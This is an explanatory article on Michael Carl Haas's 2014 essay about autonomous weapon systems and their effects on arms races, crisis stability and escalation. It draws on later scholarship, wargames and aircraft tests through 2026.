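# Michael Carl Haas's "Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Military's Smartest Toys?"

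## What was Haas's essay about, and what debate did it join?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Military's Smartest Toys?* is an essay by the security researcher Michael Carl Haas about weapons that choose and attack their own targets. The National Interest, an American foreign-policy magazine, published it on 20 November 2014. Haas asked how these weapons would affect relations between armed states: whether they would set off arms races, tempt governments to strike first in a crisis, or make a war harder to contain. Most others writing about such weapons at the time asked whether they could obey the laws of war, or whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person.

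In 2014 Haas worked in the Global Security team at the Center for Security Studies, a research centre of the technical university ETH Zurich. He listed his interests as air and missile power, military innovation, and the spread of advanced conventional weapons. These interests show in the essay, where he takes the military usefulness of new weapons seriously and draws most of his examples from strike aircraft and missiles. By 2017, when he and Fischer published an article on autonomous aircraft and targeted killing, he was also a doctoral student at Kiel University and listed the management of future crises between states among his interests.

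The magazine's headline and the line beneath it give a poor idea of what Haas thought. The word "toys" appears only in the headline. The line beneath quotes his first sentence, about "standing at the cusp of a momentous upheaval", but omits its opening words, "If the enthusiasts are to be believed", so a sceptical sentence reads as enthusiastic. Haas did expect armed machines to carry out some missions on their own, and called that future "perhaps even likely", but he did not endorse the promise of a revolution.

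### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Haas did not formally define an autonomous weapon system (AWS). The usual definition comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a US Department of Defense directive of 21 November 2012, which defines an AWS as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

Under the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon is one that can select its own targets. If a pilot picks out a tank and fires a missile that steers itself to that tank, the missile is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. If the crew instead sends a missile into an area to find tanks for itself, the missile is autonomous. A weapon that a person watches and can stop also counts as autonomous if it doesn't need approval for each shot. The international lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International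 Humanitarian Law*, gave as examples the American Aegis and Patriot air defences and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

The line between the two classes depends partly on how a weapon is used. Under the directive, a missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the intended target will come into its view, so the same missile could fall into either class. Writers drew the line in different places, which helps to explain why they disagreed about whether fully autonomous weapons already existed. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) placed them in the future, and Schmitt wrote that none had left the drawing board. But Haas pointed to a Soviet anti-ship missile, in service for decades, that by his account could find and attack its targets with no person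 directly involved.

The definition kept its meaning when the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive. The new version removed the word "human" before "operator", but it defined an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out.

### The three questions

Haas wrote about "military stability", by which he meant a condition in which weapons do not make arms races, war or escalation more likely. He broke it into three questions, which he described in terms from the Cold War.

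He asked first about arms-race stability, which is high when one side's new weapons don't drive its rivals into competitive build-ups. Such build-ups resemble a stadium crowd in which the front row stands up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, and soon everybody is standing with no better view than before. Three years after Haas, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer took up the same subject in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They quote a 1985 definition from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that describes how one side deploys a weapon, the other responds, and the response leads the first side to deploy still more.

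Crisis stability is the degree to which the forces on each side give neither a reason to strike first. Without it, a side may attack because it fears the other is about to, just as savers with no complaint against their bank may rush to withdraw their money because they fear that others will. Altmann and Sauer cite the Cold War example of ballistic missiles with several separately aimed warheads. These missiles increased each side's fear of a first strike, and so the pressure to launch its own missiles on warning of an attack, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived.

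The remaining question was whether fighting would escalate once it had started. Haas worried particularly about inadvertent escalation, which occurs when conventional operations unintentionally threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. Suppose a man trimming his side of a hedge accidentally cuts the cable of his neighbour's burglar alarm. The neighbour, finding the alarm dead, has good reason to think that a break-in has begun.

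Applying these ideas to conventional arms was not new. The signatories of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe committed themselves in its preamble to eliminating the capability for surprise attack. Altmann and Sauer treat crisis instability and escalation as a single dimension, whereas Haas kept them separate. Separating them has an advantage because a weapon may give nobody a reason to strike first and still be hard to control once the shooting starts.

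Haas reasoned that the effects would support the military case for buying the weapons if they proved harmless, but would give governments another reason to weigh the weapons' advantages against the harm to their own security if they did not. Even the worst effects would therefore not decide the matter on their own. He concluded by advising caution and serious consideration of mutual restraint, but did not call for a ban.

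### The debate in November 2014

When Haas wrote, a ban on autonomous weapons had been debated publicly for two years and among specialists for somewhat longer. The political-science blog Duck of Minerva traced the debate to a 2010 meeting in Berlin, where the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against deploying these weapons. In April 2012, the British organisation Article 36 became the first campaigning group to suggest an outright ban.

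The issue reached a wide public with *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School released on 19 November 2012. The report argued that fully autonomous weapons could not follow the basic rules of war, such as telling soldiers from civilians, and that governments should ban them in advance. It added that a robot has no compassion to keep it from killing civilians, and that a dictator could turn robots on his own people without fear of mutiny. Another of its arguments was close to Haas's subject, that political leaders would find it easier to resort to force if their own troops did not face death.

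The Pentagon issued its directive two days later, and supporters of a ban disagreed about what it meant. Mark Gubrud (2012) wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that it looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of their demand. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, read it as a general prohibition for five to ten years, with loopholes. Gubrud's reading fits the text better, because the directive sets a high threshold for permission, and the five and ten years were deadlines for renewing the document. The directive lets commanders use supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided the weapons do not select people as targets. It also permits some non-lethal uses, such as electronic jamming of equipment. Three senior officials must approve any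 other autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the conditions in cases of urgent military need.

In April 2013 the campaigners formed a coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to its *Consensus*, the coalition began in London on 23 April, led by nine non-governmental organisations. The same month, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked every state to halt at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013).

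Heyns made more cautious legal claims than the campaigners did. He allowed that autonomous weapons might comply with the law in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield, if they only returned fire. His deeper objection was moral. He argued that if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide whom to kill, no degree of technical skill can make it right. He also doubted that human supervision would be effective in practice, since a machine may decide in nanoseconds, long before a person could step in.

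States first discussed the matter in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. The talks then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members had banned blinding lasers in 1995. In November 2013, 117 of its member states agreed to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, and the meeting took place in Geneva in May 2014. Only five countries then supported a ban, according to a press headline of 16 May listed in *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, a bibliography from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

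The opponents of a ban were mostly lawyers. Schmitt replied in February 2013 that Human Rights Watch had confused weapons that are unlawful whatever the target, such as biological ones, with lawful weapons used unlawfully, such as a rifle used to shoot a civilian. On this view, even a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be a lawful weapon, because a commander could send it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far from any shipping lane. Schmitt added that human judgment can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. He called a ban "insupportable" and premature.

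Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, published a critique of *Losing Humanity* within a week of its release. They followed it in 2013 with a paper subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". Heyns tried to answer some of their arguments, including one about the threshold for war. They argued that if it is wrong to build weapons that reduce a side's own casualties, then smart bombs and drones are wrong too. Heyns replied that reducing the risk to one's own side differs in kind from removing it, because a side that risks nothing but money is hardly taking part in a war any more.

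Schmitt's distinction is a strong answer to the claim that every autonomous weapon must be illegal, but it doesn't address Haas's questions. The law Schmitt discusses applies to a weapon and its use in a particular attack, and a weapon could meet those legal requirements every time and still frighten a rival into an arms race.

### Had everyone else neglected strategy?

Haas complained that moral and legal views dominated the debate, and that its strategic side was "underexplored" and "at best, alluded to nebulously". He partly blamed activists who he thought were more prone to "righteous indignation" than to detached analysis, though he didn't name any.

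The complaint is fair for the best-known documents. Heyns gave twelve paragraphs to the conduct of war, nine to the morality of letting machines decide, seven to legal responsibility and six to the decision to go to war. He dealt with the danger of an arms race in one sentence and mentioned international stability in his conclusions without explaining how the weapons would disturb it. Three years after Haas's essay, Altmann and Sauer still found that the weapons' effect on peace and strategic stability had received "comparably little systematic attention".

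However, they allowed for exceptions and listed seven in their fourth note. Four appeared before Haas's essay: a 2004 article on military nanotechnology by Altmann and Gubrud, a 2006 book by Altmann, a chapter in Armin Krishnan's 2009 book *Killer Robots*, and Altmann's 2009 piece on arms control for uncrewed military vehicles. "Nebulously" is therefore unfair to this literature, though it was very small, and Altmann, a physicist, wrote or co-wrote three of the four works.

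By 2017 Altmann and Sauer both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Gubrud had been writing for its website since at least 2012. So much of the early work on stability came from people who wanted the weapons prohibited. Haas contrasted indignant activism with strategic analysis and overlooked the few people who were doing both.

The only easily traced mention of Haas's essay is an entry in CNAS's bibliography, which gives the author, title and date without comment. Altmann and Sauer do not include it among their exceptions. Their article resembles Haas's essay in its questions and Cold War vocabulary, but Altmann had been publishing on the subject for ten years before Haas, so the resemblance is not evidence that they borrowed from him.

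## What advantages did Haas expect, and would they start an arms race?

Haas's argument about an arms race begins with how useful autonomous weapons might be. If they were no better than existing weapons, few governments would feel the need to match a rival who bought them. In his National Interest essay, Haas stressed two advantages, one in fights between aircraft and the other in denied airspace, which is so well defended that few aircraft survive and radio links are unreliable.

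### Faster than a pilot

Haas wrote that in air combat a machine could decide faster and more consistently than a person, and that an uncrewed aircraft would be free of the limits of the human body. He relied here on Byrnes (2014), a US Air Force captain who promised in *Nightfall* that a machine-piloted fighter would bring "new and unmatched lethality to air-to-air combat". Byrnes had flown Predator and Reaper drones, according to The Week's *This laser-armed drone could blow fighter jets out of the sky*, which called the proposal controversial.

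Byrnes based his argument on the American strategist John Boyd's theory that a pilot repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts, and that whoever completes this loop faster wins. People need 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to a simple stimulus. Byrnes claimed that a computer can make millions of corrections in that time, so machines would "inevitably outfly human pilots".

Byrnes's fighter, the FQ-X, was hypothetical. He imagined it with a carbon-nanotube frame and a skin of synthetic materials that bend radar waves around the aircraft. It would fly within gun range of a crewed jet and put an explosive round into a chosen spot, such as the front of an engine. He priced two cannon rounds at $20, compared with about $300,000 for a short-range missile. His evidence that a computer could fly such a fight was a 2008 laboratory experiment at MIT, in which software learned basic fighter manoeuvres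 by itself. The flight path he reproduces from the experiment covers an area a few metres across.

Haas also quoted Byrnes's claim that a single such aircraft with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel could "wipe out an entire fleet". He omitted Byrnes's opening condition, that machine control makes every cannon round a perfect hit, and the words "left unchecked". However, he added his own caution by asking what would follow if such visions proved "even partially accurate".

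Byrnes's argument has a gap even with its conditions restored, because reaction time counts most in a close-range dogfight, and *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes combat beyond visual range as having gradually become the main kind. At that distance, the critical choices are when to use the radar and when to fire a missile, and a quarter of a second probably matters less. Byrnes relied mainly on stealth to get his aircraft past the missiles, so his case depends as much on the imagined materials as on the computer.

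### Silence in denied airspace

Haas thought that autonomy offered "by far the greatest value added" in reconnaissance and strikes deep inside defended territory. A remotely piloted drone has to exchange radio signals with its crew. An enemy can jam those signals or use the drone's transmissions to locate it. An aircraft that needs no instructions can maintain radio silence, though its commanders may then be unable to call it back.

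Altmann and Sauer accept most of this and add that cutting the link removes the delay between an operator's command and the aircraft's response. But they also mention a middle way, in which aircraft relay signals through a chain of line-of-sight connections that need not reveal their position. Byrnes suggested another. He divided an engagement into searching, stalking, closure, capture and kill, and proposed that the aircraft stay silent for most of it and contact its operator only when a moral question outweighed the risk of detection. For example, it might fire freely at uncrewed aircraft but ask before killing a person.

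The need for radio silence is therefore a strong reason to let a machine fly and search by itself. It is a weaker reason to let the machine decide to fire, since a human may be able to authorize that with a short message. The case for letting the machine decide is much stronger if the enemy can jam even short messages.

### From an advantage to an arms race

Haas wrote that new weapons that give one state a substantial edge, from iron swords to missiles with several warheads, have usually forced other states to follow. He expected the same of autonomous weapons if they proved much more capable than weapons under human control. Even reluctant armed forces might then adopt them because they wanted an edge over a competitor, feared that a competitor would adopt them first, or needed to catch up once the weapons had proved effective in battle.

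Fear is the most troublesome of these because it can take effect before anyone knows whether the weapons are any good. Byrnes wrote that "being second to market" with autonomous fighters adds risk. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except where events move faster than human reactions, as in electronic warfare. But in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, he conceded that the country might face a competitor more willing to hand authority to machines and would then have to decide how to compete.

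Haas compared a successful autonomous fighter to HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made ships launched only a few years earlier almost obsolete. Such a fighter could do the same to the most advanced air forces. He thought autonomous weapons able to break through enemy defences might have similar consequences, and that states would at first compete more over the quality of their weapons than over numbers.

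Haas worried more about particular pairs of rivals than about general modernisation, where he thought competition might be only moderate once armed forces had a basic autonomous capability. In such a pair, one side would start ahead, the other would catch up, and the first would look for a new advantage. Several rounds might pass before the balance settled at a higher level. This would require a deep rivalry and enough money on both sides to keep competing, and he thought the United States and China in particular met these conditions.

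Haas then weakened his own case by writing that the most likely course was a gradual shift, in which crewed, remotely controlled, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons coexist for decades and nothing becomes obsolete overnight. He found the effects of such a shift "difficult to fathom" but supposed, without giving a reason, that some potential for instability would remain. The Dreadnought comparison concerns sudden change, which he thought less likely.

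### What became of the aircraft he named

Haas named six aircraft projects as signs of where armed forces were heading. The projects' later history fits the gradual slide much better than the Dreadnought comparison.

| Project | What Haas wrote in 2014 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| X-47B (US Navy) | A "definite step" towards autonomous strike, though the Navy was dodging the issue | It took on fuel in flight by itself in 2015. The Navy then chose to develop an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25, instead of a strike aircraft |
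| Taranis (UK) | Now said to be "merely" semi-autonomous | No production aircraft followed. Britain later unveiled a separate project, Storm Fighter, for uncrewed companions to crewed jets |
| nEUROn (France and five partners) | Explicitly designed to demonstrate autonomous attack on ground targets | It remained a demonstrator. In 2024 France announced a combat drone that would draw on it and accompany the Rafale fighter |
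| Skat (Russia) | Apparently had the same purpose as nEUROn | It never flew. Russia turned to another design, Sukhoi's Okhotnik, which first flew in 2019 |
| Sharp Sword (China) | Little known, but unlikely to be far behind | China paraded it in 2019 as the GJ-11, and in 2025 released film of it flying with crewed fighters |
| Long-range strike bomber (US Air Force) | "Optionally manned" | It became the B-21 Raider, which first flew in 2023 with a crew on board |

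None of the six has led to an aircraft known to choose its own targets in combat. Governments' descriptions were often ambiguous. According to Altmann and Sauer, the British defence ministry called Taranis "fully autonomous", with almost no need for an operator, but also said that its weapons would always be under human control. Both statements can be true if the aircraft flies itself and a human decides when it fires, which is how most of the newer aircraft work.

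### Machine pilots and the decision to fire

Computers have become much better at flying. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a tournament for dogfighting programs from eight companies, and the winning program then beat an expert human pilot in a simulator. In December 2022 AI programs flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. But *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

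The first of those objections is no longer convincing. In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In earlier mock dogfights, people had locked on to the target while the AI flew. This time the AI did both, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. A parallel series of flights tested safety rules that keep the aircraft within limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The interceptions did not settle who would decide to shoot.

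Centaur, an AI program made by the German defence company Helsing (2025), flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* describes its third flight, on 3 June 2025, when it manoeuvred by itself against a crewed Gripen at long range. Centaur advised the pilot when to fire but left the decision to the pilot, and the weapons were simulated.

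The American programme closest to what Haas foresaw is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters under their pilots' direction. In mid-2026 one of the two competing designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired a live missile at a virtual target. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in October an F-22 pilot controlled the same type from the cockpit for the first time. At the end of November the other design, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired its first missile from an internal bay, which helps the aircraft avoid radar detection. The Air Force has ordered both into production and wants at least 500 by 2032, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). An Australian MQ-28A destroyed a real target drone on 8 December 2025, according to *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120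 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025), and Turkey's Kizilelma has also shot down an aerial target.

The American rule is that a person authorises every shot. The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. But in the same announcement Dale White, a general, says that they can carry out "the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a particular enemy jet and the aircraft then carries out the attack. If a pilot could instead approve an attack on any hostile aircraft in a given area, the machine would be selecting the target, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A change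 of software and rules might be enough to move from the first arrangement to the second.

For now the Air Force intends the first CCAs to supplement crewed fighters such as the F-35A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. In 2014 Byrnes called it "disturbing" that colleagues saw drones as wingmen for crewed fighters, because they never asked what would happen if the enemy's drones could beat those fighters. Nobody has yet tested in a war his prediction that drones could do so, and he allowed that the technology might take 30 years.

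### Does this count as an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, published in the Texas National Security Review, Scharre (2021) argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He uses political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which reserves the term for rivals of roughly equal strength that drive up each other's military spending abnormally fast. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent and sometimes by 20 or 25. The United States and China are arguably such rivals, but spending on AI is too small to meet the definition. By one estimate, the Pentagon put $5 billion into AI research in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that sum would have raised its total spending by less than one percent.

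Scharre is right about spending, but Haas made no prediction about total budgets. He described rivals who adopt a weapon because others have it or may soon get it, and who compete first over quality. The 1985 definition that Altmann and Sauer use is also about deployments and counter-deployments. States could compete intensely over autonomy with little change in their total spending, especially if most of the work is in software.

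Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. He notes that Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it, and that soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining much. He fears that with AI, each side will automate more and more to keep up with the other, until people can no longer control the pace of the fighting. He accepts that this resembles an arms race in the biological sense, in which predators and prey both become faster and neither is better off.

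Scharre also warns that states in a hurry will skimp on testing. When the US military was developing the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft, schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a known aerodynamic hazard. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre's warning explains how the fear of falling behind could do damage even during a gradual slide, which Haas's argument did not. Scharre also thinks that talk of an "arms race" may itself encourage states to take shortcuts, which is a practical reason to be careful with the phrase.

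### Costly aircraft and cheap software

Haas based his argument mainly on stealth aircraft that only a few rich states can build. He also mentioned missiles and, in passing, non-state armed groups, but the arms race he described was between great or middle powers.

Altmann and Sauer argued that the components of autonomous weapons are easier to obtain than those of nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires ores, centrifuges and a large state effort, all of which other governments can watch for and obstruct. Autonomy "comes down to software", which people can copy without effort or steal over a network. Civilian industry makes much of the rest. The price of the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to see around them had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones, which it planned to print in large batches. Altmann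 and Sauer thought people could already convert a remotely controlled drone to fire whenever a simple program recognised a pattern. They concluded that if one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very probably follow, and armed groups could too.

Haas did not claim that the copies would be as good as the originals. Sensors and weapons still largely determine what a system can do, and a crude drone cannot take on a modern air force. An army also has far more work to do if it cares about hitting the right target.

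The war in Ukraine supports them on how widely such weapons spread, but less clearly on how autonomous the weapons are. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two drones among the AI-enabled systems already in use. One is the Saker Scout, a small Ukrainian drone with four rotors. The other is Russia's Lancet, which crashes into its target, has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly can find targets by itself. That ability would not show that its crews let it choose what to attack. The paper notes that such a weapon may switch between a mode in which a person authorises the attack and one in which the AI carries it out. In much of the reported use, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is likely to cut the radio link. Under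 the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous.

Haas was therefore right that unreliable radio links would push armed forces towards autonomy, but he expected this in aircraft that fly deep into enemy territory, and it has appeared in cheap drones near the front line. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also find that uncertainty about what AI weapons can do, the second pressure Haas described, has already led several countries to invest heavily, because governments would rather overestimate the weapons than be caught without them. But because software costs little to copy, a state that gets ahead in it may not stay ahead for long. A lasting advantage of the Dreadnought kind is therefore less likely than Haas expected, but the competition can include many more states and armed groups than the pairs of rivals he had in mind.

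## Could autonomous weapons start or widen a war?

Haas also considered how states that already own autonomous weapons would behave in a crisis. He wrote in The National Interest that while the weapons wait on alert at their bases, they give an enemy no more reason to attack than crewed or remotely controlled weapons of similar ability would.

Autonomous weapons could make war more likely if they become much harder to find and destroy once they are active. Suppose State A keeps autonomous strike aircraft on a few airfields. State B can bomb them there but may be unable to stop them after they are activated, so it is tempted to attack first. A knows this and activates its aircraft early to protect them. B sees them take off, fears an attack and activates its own, so both governments have moved closer to war for defensive reasons.

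Haas added that an enemy would have another reason to strike early if the aircraft depended on a few exposed centres for their instructions. But he thought designers could avoid such weak points.

The doubtful step in this argument is activation. Every aircraft is easier to destroy on the ground than in the air, and Haas did not explain why switching on the software matters more than taking off. An autonomous aircraft may be harder to find in flight because it need not transmit, but a stealthy crewed bomber has much the same advantage. By Haas's account, commanders can also recall an autonomous aircraft as easily as a crewed one until it enters denied airspace, so early activation need not commit anyone to an attack. He concluded that the weapons "need not provide any clear-cut first-move advantages".

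Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, was more pessimistic in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He argued that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed might fear a sudden, crippling blow and strike first, because otherwise it would have to respond from a much weaker position. This could happen without the weapons being activated, but only if they were good enough to deliver such a blow.

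### Software in a crisis

Haas also considered what would happen if states used autonomous weapons during a crisis, for example to patrol disputed waters. Each government would have to guess both what its opponent intended and what the opponent's software might do regardless. Haas called the software "an additional actor participating in the crisis", though one tightly constrained by its algorithms and mission. He admitted that much the same was true of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber and missile force of the Cold War, which sometimes acted without effective political supervision.

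This uncertainty might also help to keep the peace. Haas borrowed the economist Thomas Schelling's phrase "a threat that leaves something to chance". Schelling recognized that a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be close to suicide. A government can more believably threaten a step that might lead to war by accident. If both sides can see that they may lose control of events, both have a reason to back off, and Haas thought autonomous weapons might have this effect.

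However, such a threat works only if the opponent notices it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Horowitz, a political scientist, ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities until 2024.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describes a small test, a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies, all heavily equipped with autonomous systems. Players changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. According to Fukuda's 2020 account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, the American and Japanese side held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with its ships' missile defences set to full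 autonomy. The Chinese side only watched. The signal didn't provoke it, but doesn't seem to have restrained it either, because its next move was to blockade a Japanese port.

### Does shooting down a machine lead to war?

Haas thought governments would be more willing to attack a weapon with nobody on board. An attacker might expect to get away with it, misjudge the reaction and start a war. Most of the evidence on this concerns remotely piloted drones. These also carry no crew, but a person still decides what they do, so the evidence bears only indirectly on autonomous weapons.

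The most careful test is Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response to an attack. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

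None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, whereas all three teams that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that they were the three that lost a crew.

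Lin-Greenberg then put a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if the crewed aircraft's pilot survived. A pilot's death therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that elected leaders might choose differently. His teams also responded to a script instead of a live opponent.

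Real incidents mostly fit his results. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. On 20 June 2019 Iran destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk drone worth about $130 million. President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States replied with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the lack of a crew with preventing a wider war. But Trump had, by his own account, called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due. In March 2023, according to the US military, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to bring it down in the water. The United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

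Attackers who expected no retaliation for destroying a drone have therefore usually been right, which weakens Haas's argument that such an attack could start a war by miscalculation. But the lack of retaliation may also make attacks more common. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. He has since argued that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

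In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) expected much the same of autonomous weapons. In one of his scenarios, an American F-35 fighter is patrolling with four autonomous aircraft when a Chinese drone comes too close, and one of the four rams it. Both governments protest and send more uncrewed patrols, but neither has dead pilots to avenge. Leys concluded that the weapons might make such crises "more likely but less dangerous".

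In the RAND game, however, attacks on uncrewed systems led to escalation. According to Fukuda, Chinese forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and then shot down autonomous aircraft that were hunting their submarines. The American and Japanese side responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued. This outcome is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's argument, because he expects repeated attacks on drones to eventually bring a stronger response.

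According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND must be using the term more loosely than Haas did, because no nuclear forces came under threat in the events Fukuda describes. Those events also suggest that confusion mattered at least as much as speed. China had sent one destroyer to blockade one port on the advice of its AI, and the Americans could see no point in it. The game was exploratory, and it can't show how much autonomy contributed because there was no second version fought with ordinary weapons.

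RAND's researchers thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in danger. The American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement, and China to the second. But the American and Japanese side lost the initiative, which might tempt a real government to abandon the safer arrangement.

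### A strike after the ceasefire

Haas wanted offensive weapons to have recallability once fighting has begun, meaning that their owners can call them back or redirect them after launch. He doubted that autonomous weapons would have it. For example, an autonomous aircraft might be among the first to enter denied airspace one afternoon to hunt for radars and missile launchers. Radio silence and jamming may keep it out of contact for twelve hours or more, depending on its fuel. If the two governments agree to a ceasefire at midnight, its owners may be unable to stop it from destroying a launcher three hours later.

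The enemy's leaders must now decide whether the other side has broken the agreement on purpose. The owner's leaders can only explain that they cannot stop the aircraft. Haas mentioned only a change in "the political situation", not a ceasefire, but Leys worked out a very similar case at sea. In his scenario, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships, and each side then destroys much of the other's satellite network. Two weeks later, during a ceasefire, a submersible that has not received the news sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they can't call the submersibles off, and China abandons the talks. Leys drew on another of Schelling's ideas, that a state needs to make believable promises as well as threats, and a government cannot credibly promise peace if it cannot stop its own weapons.

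Haas pointed out that autonomous aircraft are at least easier to recall than ballistic missiles. But a missile lands within about half an hour, while the aircraft in the example stays dangerous all night, which leaves much more time for the political situation to change.

Some of this risk looks avoidable. An aircraft that keeps radio silence can still listen, so commanders could broadcast an order to stop. An enemy that wanted the ceasefire to last could switch off its jammers. Engineers could also program the aircraft to stop attacking after a set number of hours unless it receives new orders. But the broadcast will fail if the war has destroyed the satellites or transmitters it needs, and a time limit reduces some of the endurance that makes the aircraft worth buying.

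Haas conceded that submarines routinely pose similar risks, though not over the enemy's home territory. He cited the British submarine Conqueror's sinking of the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano in the 1982 Falklands War. The attack is notorious partly because Peru was then trying to broker a peace. But it is a poor example of lost control, since British ministers had approved it that day and Conqueror had received the order.

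### Hitting the wrong target

An aircraft that cannot communicate with its operators also has to identify its targets by itself. Haas expected it to compare its sensor data with descriptions that people had loaded before take-off. An enemy who knows this might try to fool the aircraft by putting weapons in busy city streets or beside a nuclear power station, disguising them as something it is not allowed to attack, or making a protected building look like a military one. The enemy could also use dummies, smoke and false electronic signals.

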